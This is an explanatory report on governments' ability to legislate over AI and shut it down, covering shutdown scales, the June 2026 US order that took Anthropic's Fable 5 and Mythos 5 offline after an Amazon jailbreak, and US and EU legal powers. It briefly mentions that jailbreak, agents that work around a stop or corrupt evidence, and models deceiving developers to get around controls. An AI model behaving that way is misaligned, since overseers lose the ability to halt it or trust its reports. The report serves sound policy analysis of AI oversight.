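# Whether governments can still legislate over AI and switch it off

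## What it takes for a government to control AI

To control artificial intelligence (AI), a government must be able to legislate and to shut AI down. Legislating means passing and enforcing laws that restrict how companies build, sell and use AI. Shutting AI down means stopping a system that people already use. Governments have long done both with older technologies. They set safety rules for aircraft and chemical plants, and they ground the aircraft and close the plants when the rules fail. They have only begun to do so with AI. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button "or a similar procedure", and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached the US Congress in July 2026.

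A government's ability to legislate over AI and its ability to shut AI down depend on each other. If it cannot shut a system down, it has little more than fines and lawsuits to use against a defiant company. A government unable to pass new laws has to rely on powers that lawmakers wrote for other purposes, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

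A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to halt, suspend or restrict an AI system. A company nearly always holds the shutdown capability, the technical means of carrying out the order.

### Legal authority and practical power

A government can have legal authority over an AI system without practical power over it, or practical power without legal authority. It has legal authority when a law entitles it to order the system shut down. It has practical power when such an order would work, meaning that someone is able to stop the system and the state can make them do it.

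If thousands of people have already copied a model onto their own machines, a minister with full statutory authority to halt it will achieve very little by ordering it stopped. Dependence on a system can make that authority similarly ineffective, even if no copies exist. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI failures might grow into catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation can keep both the legal right and the physical access it needs to switch a system off, and still find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to get the work done.

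A government may be able to switch AI off but lack the legal authority to do so, a case that gets less attention than the reverse. Officials could stop the machines by sending police to a data centre or pressuring the electricity supplier to cut the power. But if no law permits this, a government that respects its own courts cannot plan on it.

This mismatch is central to the legal scholar Oren Perez's account of AI systems that act on their own, *The Law of Stop* (2026). The body with the authority to stop a system may lack the technical means. Whoever notices the danger first may have neither, and the company that earns money from the system may have little reason to interrupt it. In Perez's study of past AI incidents, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes and fraud, and technical capacity for vehicles and robots.

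### The parts of a deployed system

An AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between nodes, which are arranged in layers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed examples through these layers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the results improve. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and each answer needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

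Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. A developer that keeps the weights can offer a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and which users reach over a network. The developer can then end the service for everybody by shutting the model down. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot switch off the copies that other people download.

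Users rarely interact with an AI model directly. They usually use a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Other companies build products on a hosted model by sending it requests through a programming interface, so a shop's customer-service bot may depend on a model that the shop has never possessed. The shop can switch off its bot but has no control over the model.

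*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, finds that nearly all AI deployments depend on big cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for computing, storage and networking. A cloud company can cut off a customer's servers, and the data centre's operator or electric utility can cut its power. Export controls can stop suppliers from selling a buyer new chips but, as Perez notes, they do nothing about chips already running.

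AI agents add another part to control. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account, under little supervision. Perez distinguishes the model inside an agent from the program that runs the agent. When a user asks for an email to be sent, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends it. This makes it easier to stop an agent, because the program is ordinary software and its owner can revoke its passwords whatever the model produces. However, the model and the program often run on different companies' servers. Shutting down the program leaves the model running for its other users, and instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out after it is stopped.

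No single entity controls the whole of this chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes, but a small number of companies account for most of the ties within it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to trace the dealings of about 4,500 organisations. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 85.5% of the ties in chips and computing, and 84.6% of those in models. When organisations were ranked by how far upstream they are as suppliers, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC came first, and the United States, India, US federal agencies and the US military ranked lowest.

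That ranking covers only supply, so it includes governments as customers but not as lawmakers. The data also lean towards English-language coverage of large model developers, and they count deals regardless of their value. Even so, the concentration makes a shutdown easier, because the order has to reach only a few companies. But the government that gives the order may be buying its own AI from those companies.

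### Scales of shutdown

"Can AI be switched off?" has no single answer, because a shutdown can cover anything from one account to every system on Earth.

| What stops | Who has to act | What goes on running |
|---|---|---|
| One user's access | The company that provides the service | The service, for everyone else |
| One service, such as an app or an agent | The company that deploys it, or its cloud host | The model underneath, for other customers |
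| One model | The developer and every cloud company that serves the model | Other models, and any copies of the weights in other hands |
| All of one company's models | The company, or the data centres that host it | Competitors' models |
| All AI in one country | Every provider, host and owner of a capable machine there | AI abroad, which users may still reach over the network |
| All AI in the world | Every government with AI on its territory | Whatever runs on machines that nobody has found |

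A government can shut off a single account or a single hosted service, because one company controls it and can be legally ordered to shut it off. The shutdown can still affect people the order doesn't cover. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the two models from everyone.

A whole model is harder to stop, because companies resell access to it. Cen and colleagues record that OpenAI supplies its models through Google Cloud and Microsoft, and that the Chinese company ByteDance has used them under a licence from Microsoft Azure. An order to stop a model has to cover all of these channels. The developer of an open-weight model can do little more than take down its own service and the download page.

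Whether a government can shut down AI across a country depends mainly on which machines run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as relatively straightforward if the systems run only in data centres, and much more difficult once they have spread to personal computers. Data centres are easier to find because they are large and draw a lot of power, while a personal computer running an open-weight model looks like any other. A worldwide shutdown would face the same difficulty in every country at once, and no world legislature exists to order it.

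Hosted AI services can always be switched off, and they are usually what people have in mind when they insist that this is true of all AI. Those who disagree also have a good case, but they are usually thinking of published weights or of AI worldwide.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a switch is only a device, and that stopping a machine is a practice that laws and institutions have to organise. Any such practice has to settle four questions:

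- What can be halted, at what point, how quickly, and with what damage to bystanders?
- Who may order the halt, under what conditions, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify it? Where a law fixes that evidence in advance, it sets a trigger.
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide on a halt, or dispute one?

He begins with an escalator, which is about as easy to stop as a machine can be. Anyone present may press the red button, which halts the steps at once and is generally safe to use. The evidence that the escalator should be stopped is a person in visible trouble, which takes no expertise to recognise.

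Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows about a dozen people walking past. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, a passer-by called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. No one pressed the stop button for more than twenty minutes, until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

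All four questions had good answers that morning, and the stop still did not happen in time. Bystanders do often help. Perez cites research on camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. The transit authority responded to the failure with a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) records that in June passers-by stopped another escalator that had trapped someone by loose clothing, and the person was unhurt. Axios (2026) reported that the escalator at Davis caught a second rider on 31 July, and this time a bystander hit the button; it took about two minutes. These few cases cannot show that the campaign made the difference, but they do show that the same kind of button, under the same rules, was used in time to save one person and not another.

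Every shutdown power involves a trade-off between stopping too little and stopping too much. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw riders off their feet, so London's railway byelaws punish anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when clothing caught in the machinery.

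Perez also describes machines that are harder to stop. Cutting the power to a chemical plant mid-reaction can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff have to shut it down in a set order. The person who sees a hazard may not have the authority to order a shutdown. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but gave the authority to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. On a railway, stopping one train affects all the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate.

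AI agents combine these difficulties. Several companies can each halt only part of the system. The company that runs the agent largely decides for itself whether the evidence justifies a stop, and knowledge of the harm is scattered among the developer, deployer and user. Unlike an escalator, an agent may also work around the stop or corrupt the evidence. These problems apply most to highly autonomous agents. An ordinary hosted chatbot is technically nearly as easy to halt as an escalator, but a passer-by cannot see that it has become dangerous.

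### The conditions for control

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that switching a system off works when people can detect the danger in time, locate the system on machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. A government needs to meet several more conditions because it acts through laws and companies and alongside other governments. Suspending one account takes little more than a rule and a company that follows it. Shutting down a widely used model, or all AI in a country, can require all eight of the following conditions, and the order may fail if even one is missing.

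1. Some public body has the legal authority to order a shutdown at the scale that the danger requires.
2. Where that authority is missing, the legislature can still create it, even against the opposition of the companies it would restrict.
3. Evidence of the danger reaches officials while a shutdown can still prevent harm, and it does not come solely from the company under suspicion.
4. The order has technical reach: the companies that receive it have a working shutdown capability, and together they control every part that has to stop.
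5. No copies of the model run where the order cannot reach them.
6. Other governments cooperate when the developer, the servers or the weights are in their territory.
7. The country can afford the shutdown, which usually means that hospitals, banks and utilities have a fallback, a way to keep a service running without the AI system.
8. The institutions that hold the power are still willing to use it, including when the system is popular, profitable or part of their own daily work.

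## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, an AI developer based in San Francisco, to withdraw its two most capable models from all users worldwide. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the government had never before openly limited the release of a frontier model. The shutdown was technically simple, but most other details are disputed, including how dangerous the models were and whether Anthropic had refused to cooperate.

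### From a phone call to a shutdown

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that might help a cyberattack. Anyone with a good enough jailbreak, a trick for getting past such safeguards, would in effect have had access to Mythos 5.

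The administration already distrusted Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic then told officials that it had opened an earlier version of Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms customer when officials asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

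The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

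Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a national security threat. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It was based on export-control law, and lawyers disagree about whether that law covers hosted models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

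Officials, including cabinet members, tried that day to persuade the company to take the models down, but it kept them running despite a request and an ultimatum. It took them down within five hours of a binding order.

### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. Anthropic says that the researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

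The government considered this serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, who claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official said that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings. Lutnick's letter raised a different concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two concerns are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could also use the jailbreak, but the letter did not set out the evidence for either.

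Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

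These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific, and some outsiders supported the company. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government has made little of its technical case public. Six weeks after the order, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

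Officials could still reasonably have worried, because a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a harmful one. Testers from Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would find one.

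The other factual dispute is whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. In *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied to Axios that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also maintains that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". If that is what happened, officials could easily have heard a refusal while Anthropic thought it was still negotiating.

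### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Access eventually came back in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Licence requirement dropped for listed organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
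| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back online worldwide | Back online, with talks continuing on access for more partners |

The controls on Fable therefore lasted 18 days, and users got it back on the day after that.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense for an export control, because officials could name the organisations that would receive it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. It also means a narrower measure than a worldwide shutdown was possible, at least for Mythos, once the two sides had agreed on a list of recipients.

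In the 26 June letter, which Axios describes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick judged that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, and to revise the list of approved organisations at any time.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

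The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists the conditions Lutnick attached to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, report any malicious use it found to the government, and help write standards for later models. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside computing power for government testing.

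Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the jailbreak that triggered the shutdown would have scored low.

Perez sees value in how the reopening went in steps and depended on evidence, since existing legal provisions for stopping AI barely cover that stage. But the steps emerged from private bargaining, so a developer facing the next order could not have read them beforehand.

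Anthropic kept the division between a public model and a restricted one. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit without a ruling

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. They requested a reply by 26 June.

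At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and argued that they did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that it "was based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI praised Fable's original safeguards, unless the researchers there formed that opinion after the order.

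Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the federal government on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company, based in San Jose, California, builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled in that case on whether the order was lawful. A shutdown that ends within weeks can easily escape review, because the harm occurs before a court considers whether the order is lawful.

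### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the government held back a second company's model without an order. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the offices stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

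OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners got access.

Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June ruled out reading its framework as a mandatory licensing scheme for new models. When news of the wider release came out, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

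Anthropic's example must have made the request harder to refuse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had reportedly been working with the administration on the release since before Fable went offline. In July, Kessler made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

A request like this is quicker than an order, needs no statute, and leaves courts no formal decision to review. But this one succeeded with a model the public did not yet have, so it delayed OpenAI without taking a service away from any existing customer.

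### What made this shutdown easy

The June order shows that a government can cut off public access to a hosted frontier model in one evening, though conditions in this case were favourable.

Anthropic, an American company, obeyed the order even though it considered it wrong. It had argued publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in statute. Because Anthropic complied, the government did not have to send police to a data centre or instruct a cloud company to cut off its servers. It is unknown whether the government could have enforced the order against a developer that ignored it, or one based abroad.

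Officials got the evidence from outside the company under suspicion, as a government needs to, but partly because Jassy was already on the phone. The danger lay in what people might do with the models, and neither model was acting on its own or trying to avoid being stopped.

The order was also politically easy, because the administration was already feuding with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The administration's readiness to act against Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a company it liked or depended on.

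Few users could have come to depend on Fable, which had been public for only three days. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could fall back on a slightly weaker one. A government would face a different decision if it had to stop all of a company's models, or a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

Finally, Anthropic had not published the weights, so nobody else had a copy to keep running. Comparable abilities were already spreading to other models. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites a simulated cyberattack that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos in three. Lutnick's letter also had no effect on Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, two strong models that Krikorian says Chinese companies released for anyone to download around the time of the ban.

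## Which legal powers to stop an AI system exist today

No American statute gives officials a general power to shut down AI models. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used a law that Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands. The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China have AI laws that include powers to stop AI systems, but most of these powers are for taking a product off the market or suspending one service. Very few let an official halt a running system. Older laws on aviation, privacy and consumer protection often give governments more useful powers.

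### Export controls in the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can publish a new control that applies to everyone, or privately notify one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department's letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a named frontier model.

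The order covered foreigners living in the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil has exported it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats the code as sent to India. The rule treats permanent residents as Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the rule can also affect a developer's customers, whose foreign staff may use internal tools that send requests to the controlled model.

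Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited. A section of the 2018 act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

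Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns listed countries, but the order shut out every foreign national, including Canadians. The section of the act has an interagency and public notice process, and in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office, four House members asked whether the department had followed it. Later testimony that no other department had reviewed the order suggests that the department had not.

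A more basic difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export. That depends on what the department thinks crosses the border: the model's weights, its outputs, or only access to it.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. BIS briefly controlled them under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded it in November 2026. But a hosted model's weights stay with the developer, so a control on weights alone would not have stopped people from using Fable. It would also have denied some of Anthropic's foreign researchers access to the weights, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak.

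Outputs do cross borders. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory could justify banning particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the outputs in question did not exist yet, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

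In practice, the order stopped remote use, where the department's case is weakest. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

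The department can argue that access to a model can reveal part of what its weights contain. A rival can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that foreign developers do this, which is called distillation. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, since a skilled programmer can work backwards from a compiled program towards its source code, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover compiled programs.

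BIS itself appears to have believed it needed a new law. It had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it license remote access by foreign persons as well as exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent time on American chips they are not allowed to buy. In the floor debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, called this a major loophole. Representative Amo, speaking for the other party, agreed that existing law did not "explicitly cover" remote access.

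A judge would probably notice that five months before the order, both the House and the bureau had acted as if this power did not exist. But a vote in one chamber does not settle what a 2018 statute means, and the bill had not become law by mid-November.

Even the Remote Access Security Act would cover only foreign persons, so export control is an odd way to shut AI down. Americans lost access to Fable in June only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to identify foreign users, the next such order could leave a dangerous model available to every American, including those who misuse it. The export regulations also exempt software that its owner has already published widely. The Diffusion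 Rule made the same exception for published weights, so export law offers little power to stop open-weight models.

In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to the remote use of chips. The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Previously, most export controls applied when a chip changed hands. Chips already installed abroad can now need new authorisation if their owner starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) finds that the rule also covers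 remote computing used to train or supply models for those companies.

This lets the US government cut off the computing power behind some foreign AI, and BIS can use "is informed" letters here too. But the legal doubt is the same as in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and questions whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

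Companies also cannot tell what would prompt another letter about a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the Commerce Department already tests frontier models, but that there is no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Officials might act only when a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or whenever it has any sensitive ability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in a holding category of its control list, which would at least let developers check their models against them.

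### Other powers in American law

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June says it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and it creates no power to stop an AI system. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the separate June directive exactly the preclearance regime that the order said it was not creating.

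The disclaimer has little legal effect on the Commerce Department, though the complaint is fair as a criticism of policy. The disclaimer limits what one section of the executive order authorises and does not reduce the powers Congress granted elsewhere. A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review and still receive an export-control letter, and HSF Kramer concludes that not taking part carries significant risk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed in September, recommends audits and controls but includes no provision for halting a system.

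Emergency law might give the president a somewhat better argument for restricting cloud services. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used the act to ban certain cloud-based services to Russia, a closer precedent for a hosted model than the export regulations offer. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act, and a model's answers may well count as such. Harvard Law Review considers this route even shakier than the one Lutnick took. An existing emergency order on information technology is no better suited, since it was meant to keep foreign products out of American networks. These powers also depend on a foreign connection, so they give the president no obvious way to stop an American model from serving American users.

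The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can have a model destroyed. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained face recognition on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete the face data and any models or algorithms developed with it. In 2024 the FTC obtained a court order that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived" from them.

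These orders are stronger than a suspension because they remove the capability as well as its use. They are also slow, and the misconduct behind them concerned people's images and data. The FTC would have much less basis for acting against a dangerous model that a company had trained lawfully and described honestly. Perez adds that outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion, since anyone with access can copy weights quickly. In both cases the FTC relied on the company's own sworn statement.

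Courts can stop an AI system by injunction if someone sues. Under the usual federal test for a preliminary injunction, a claimant has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Among 1,213 recorded AI incidents, Perez attributes 41 stops to courts, 28 of them on public-law grounds. One court suspended facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, and another set aside a debt that Australia's automated welfare system had wrongly assessed. Somebody has to know about the harm and be able to afford a case, so court action suits an affected passenger better than a country facing a harm that has not happened yet.

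Courts can also block a government's order to halt an activity. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the halt as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that doing so was not contempt of court. An official who shut down all frontier models because one had failed could face the same objection.

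The power to stop AI is much clearer when it runs inside a machine that already has a regulator. In 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. An automated flight-control system proved central to the problem. In 2023, California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A federal recall of two million Teslas that year was carried out through a software update, and every car stayed on the road. These agencies can act quickly because they already license the aircraft or set the terms on which the vehicle may operate, but no comparable agency licenses general-purpose AI models.

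State AI laws add little power to stop an AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier developers report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither law lets the state stop the model after an incident.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides the power to stop AI among companies, national authorities and the European Commission. Most of its provisions concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or safety equipment.

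| Provision | Who acts | What they can stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseer, using a stop function that the provider must build | A high-risk system in operation | The overseer's judgement |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk |
| Article 79 | The national market surveillance authority | An AI system's use or sale | A finding that the system presents a risk and breaks the Act |
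| Article 82 | The same authority | A high-risk system that complies with the Act | A finding that it is a risk all the same |
| Article 83 | The same authority | The sale or supply of a high-risk system | Persistent formal faults, such as missing safety documents |
| Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |

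The stop button and the duty to suspend act directly on a running system, but private parties control the button and bear the duty. No public authority may press the button, and a deployer has to suspend a system only when it has reason to think the system poses a risk.

National authorities can order a recall, but the process is longer. The Act defines a recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system already supplied. Under Article 79, the authority first evaluates the system and then gives the operator up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority imposes its own measures only if the operator fails to act. Reports of serious incidents can take up to 15 days to arrive, or ten after a death. By comparison, both models were offline within five hours of the June order. Perez also finds that the Act never requires anyone to confirm that a system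 has stopped.

The duty to act can also pass to a company that is less able to switch off the underlying model. A business that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider, even though the original developer may still run that model.

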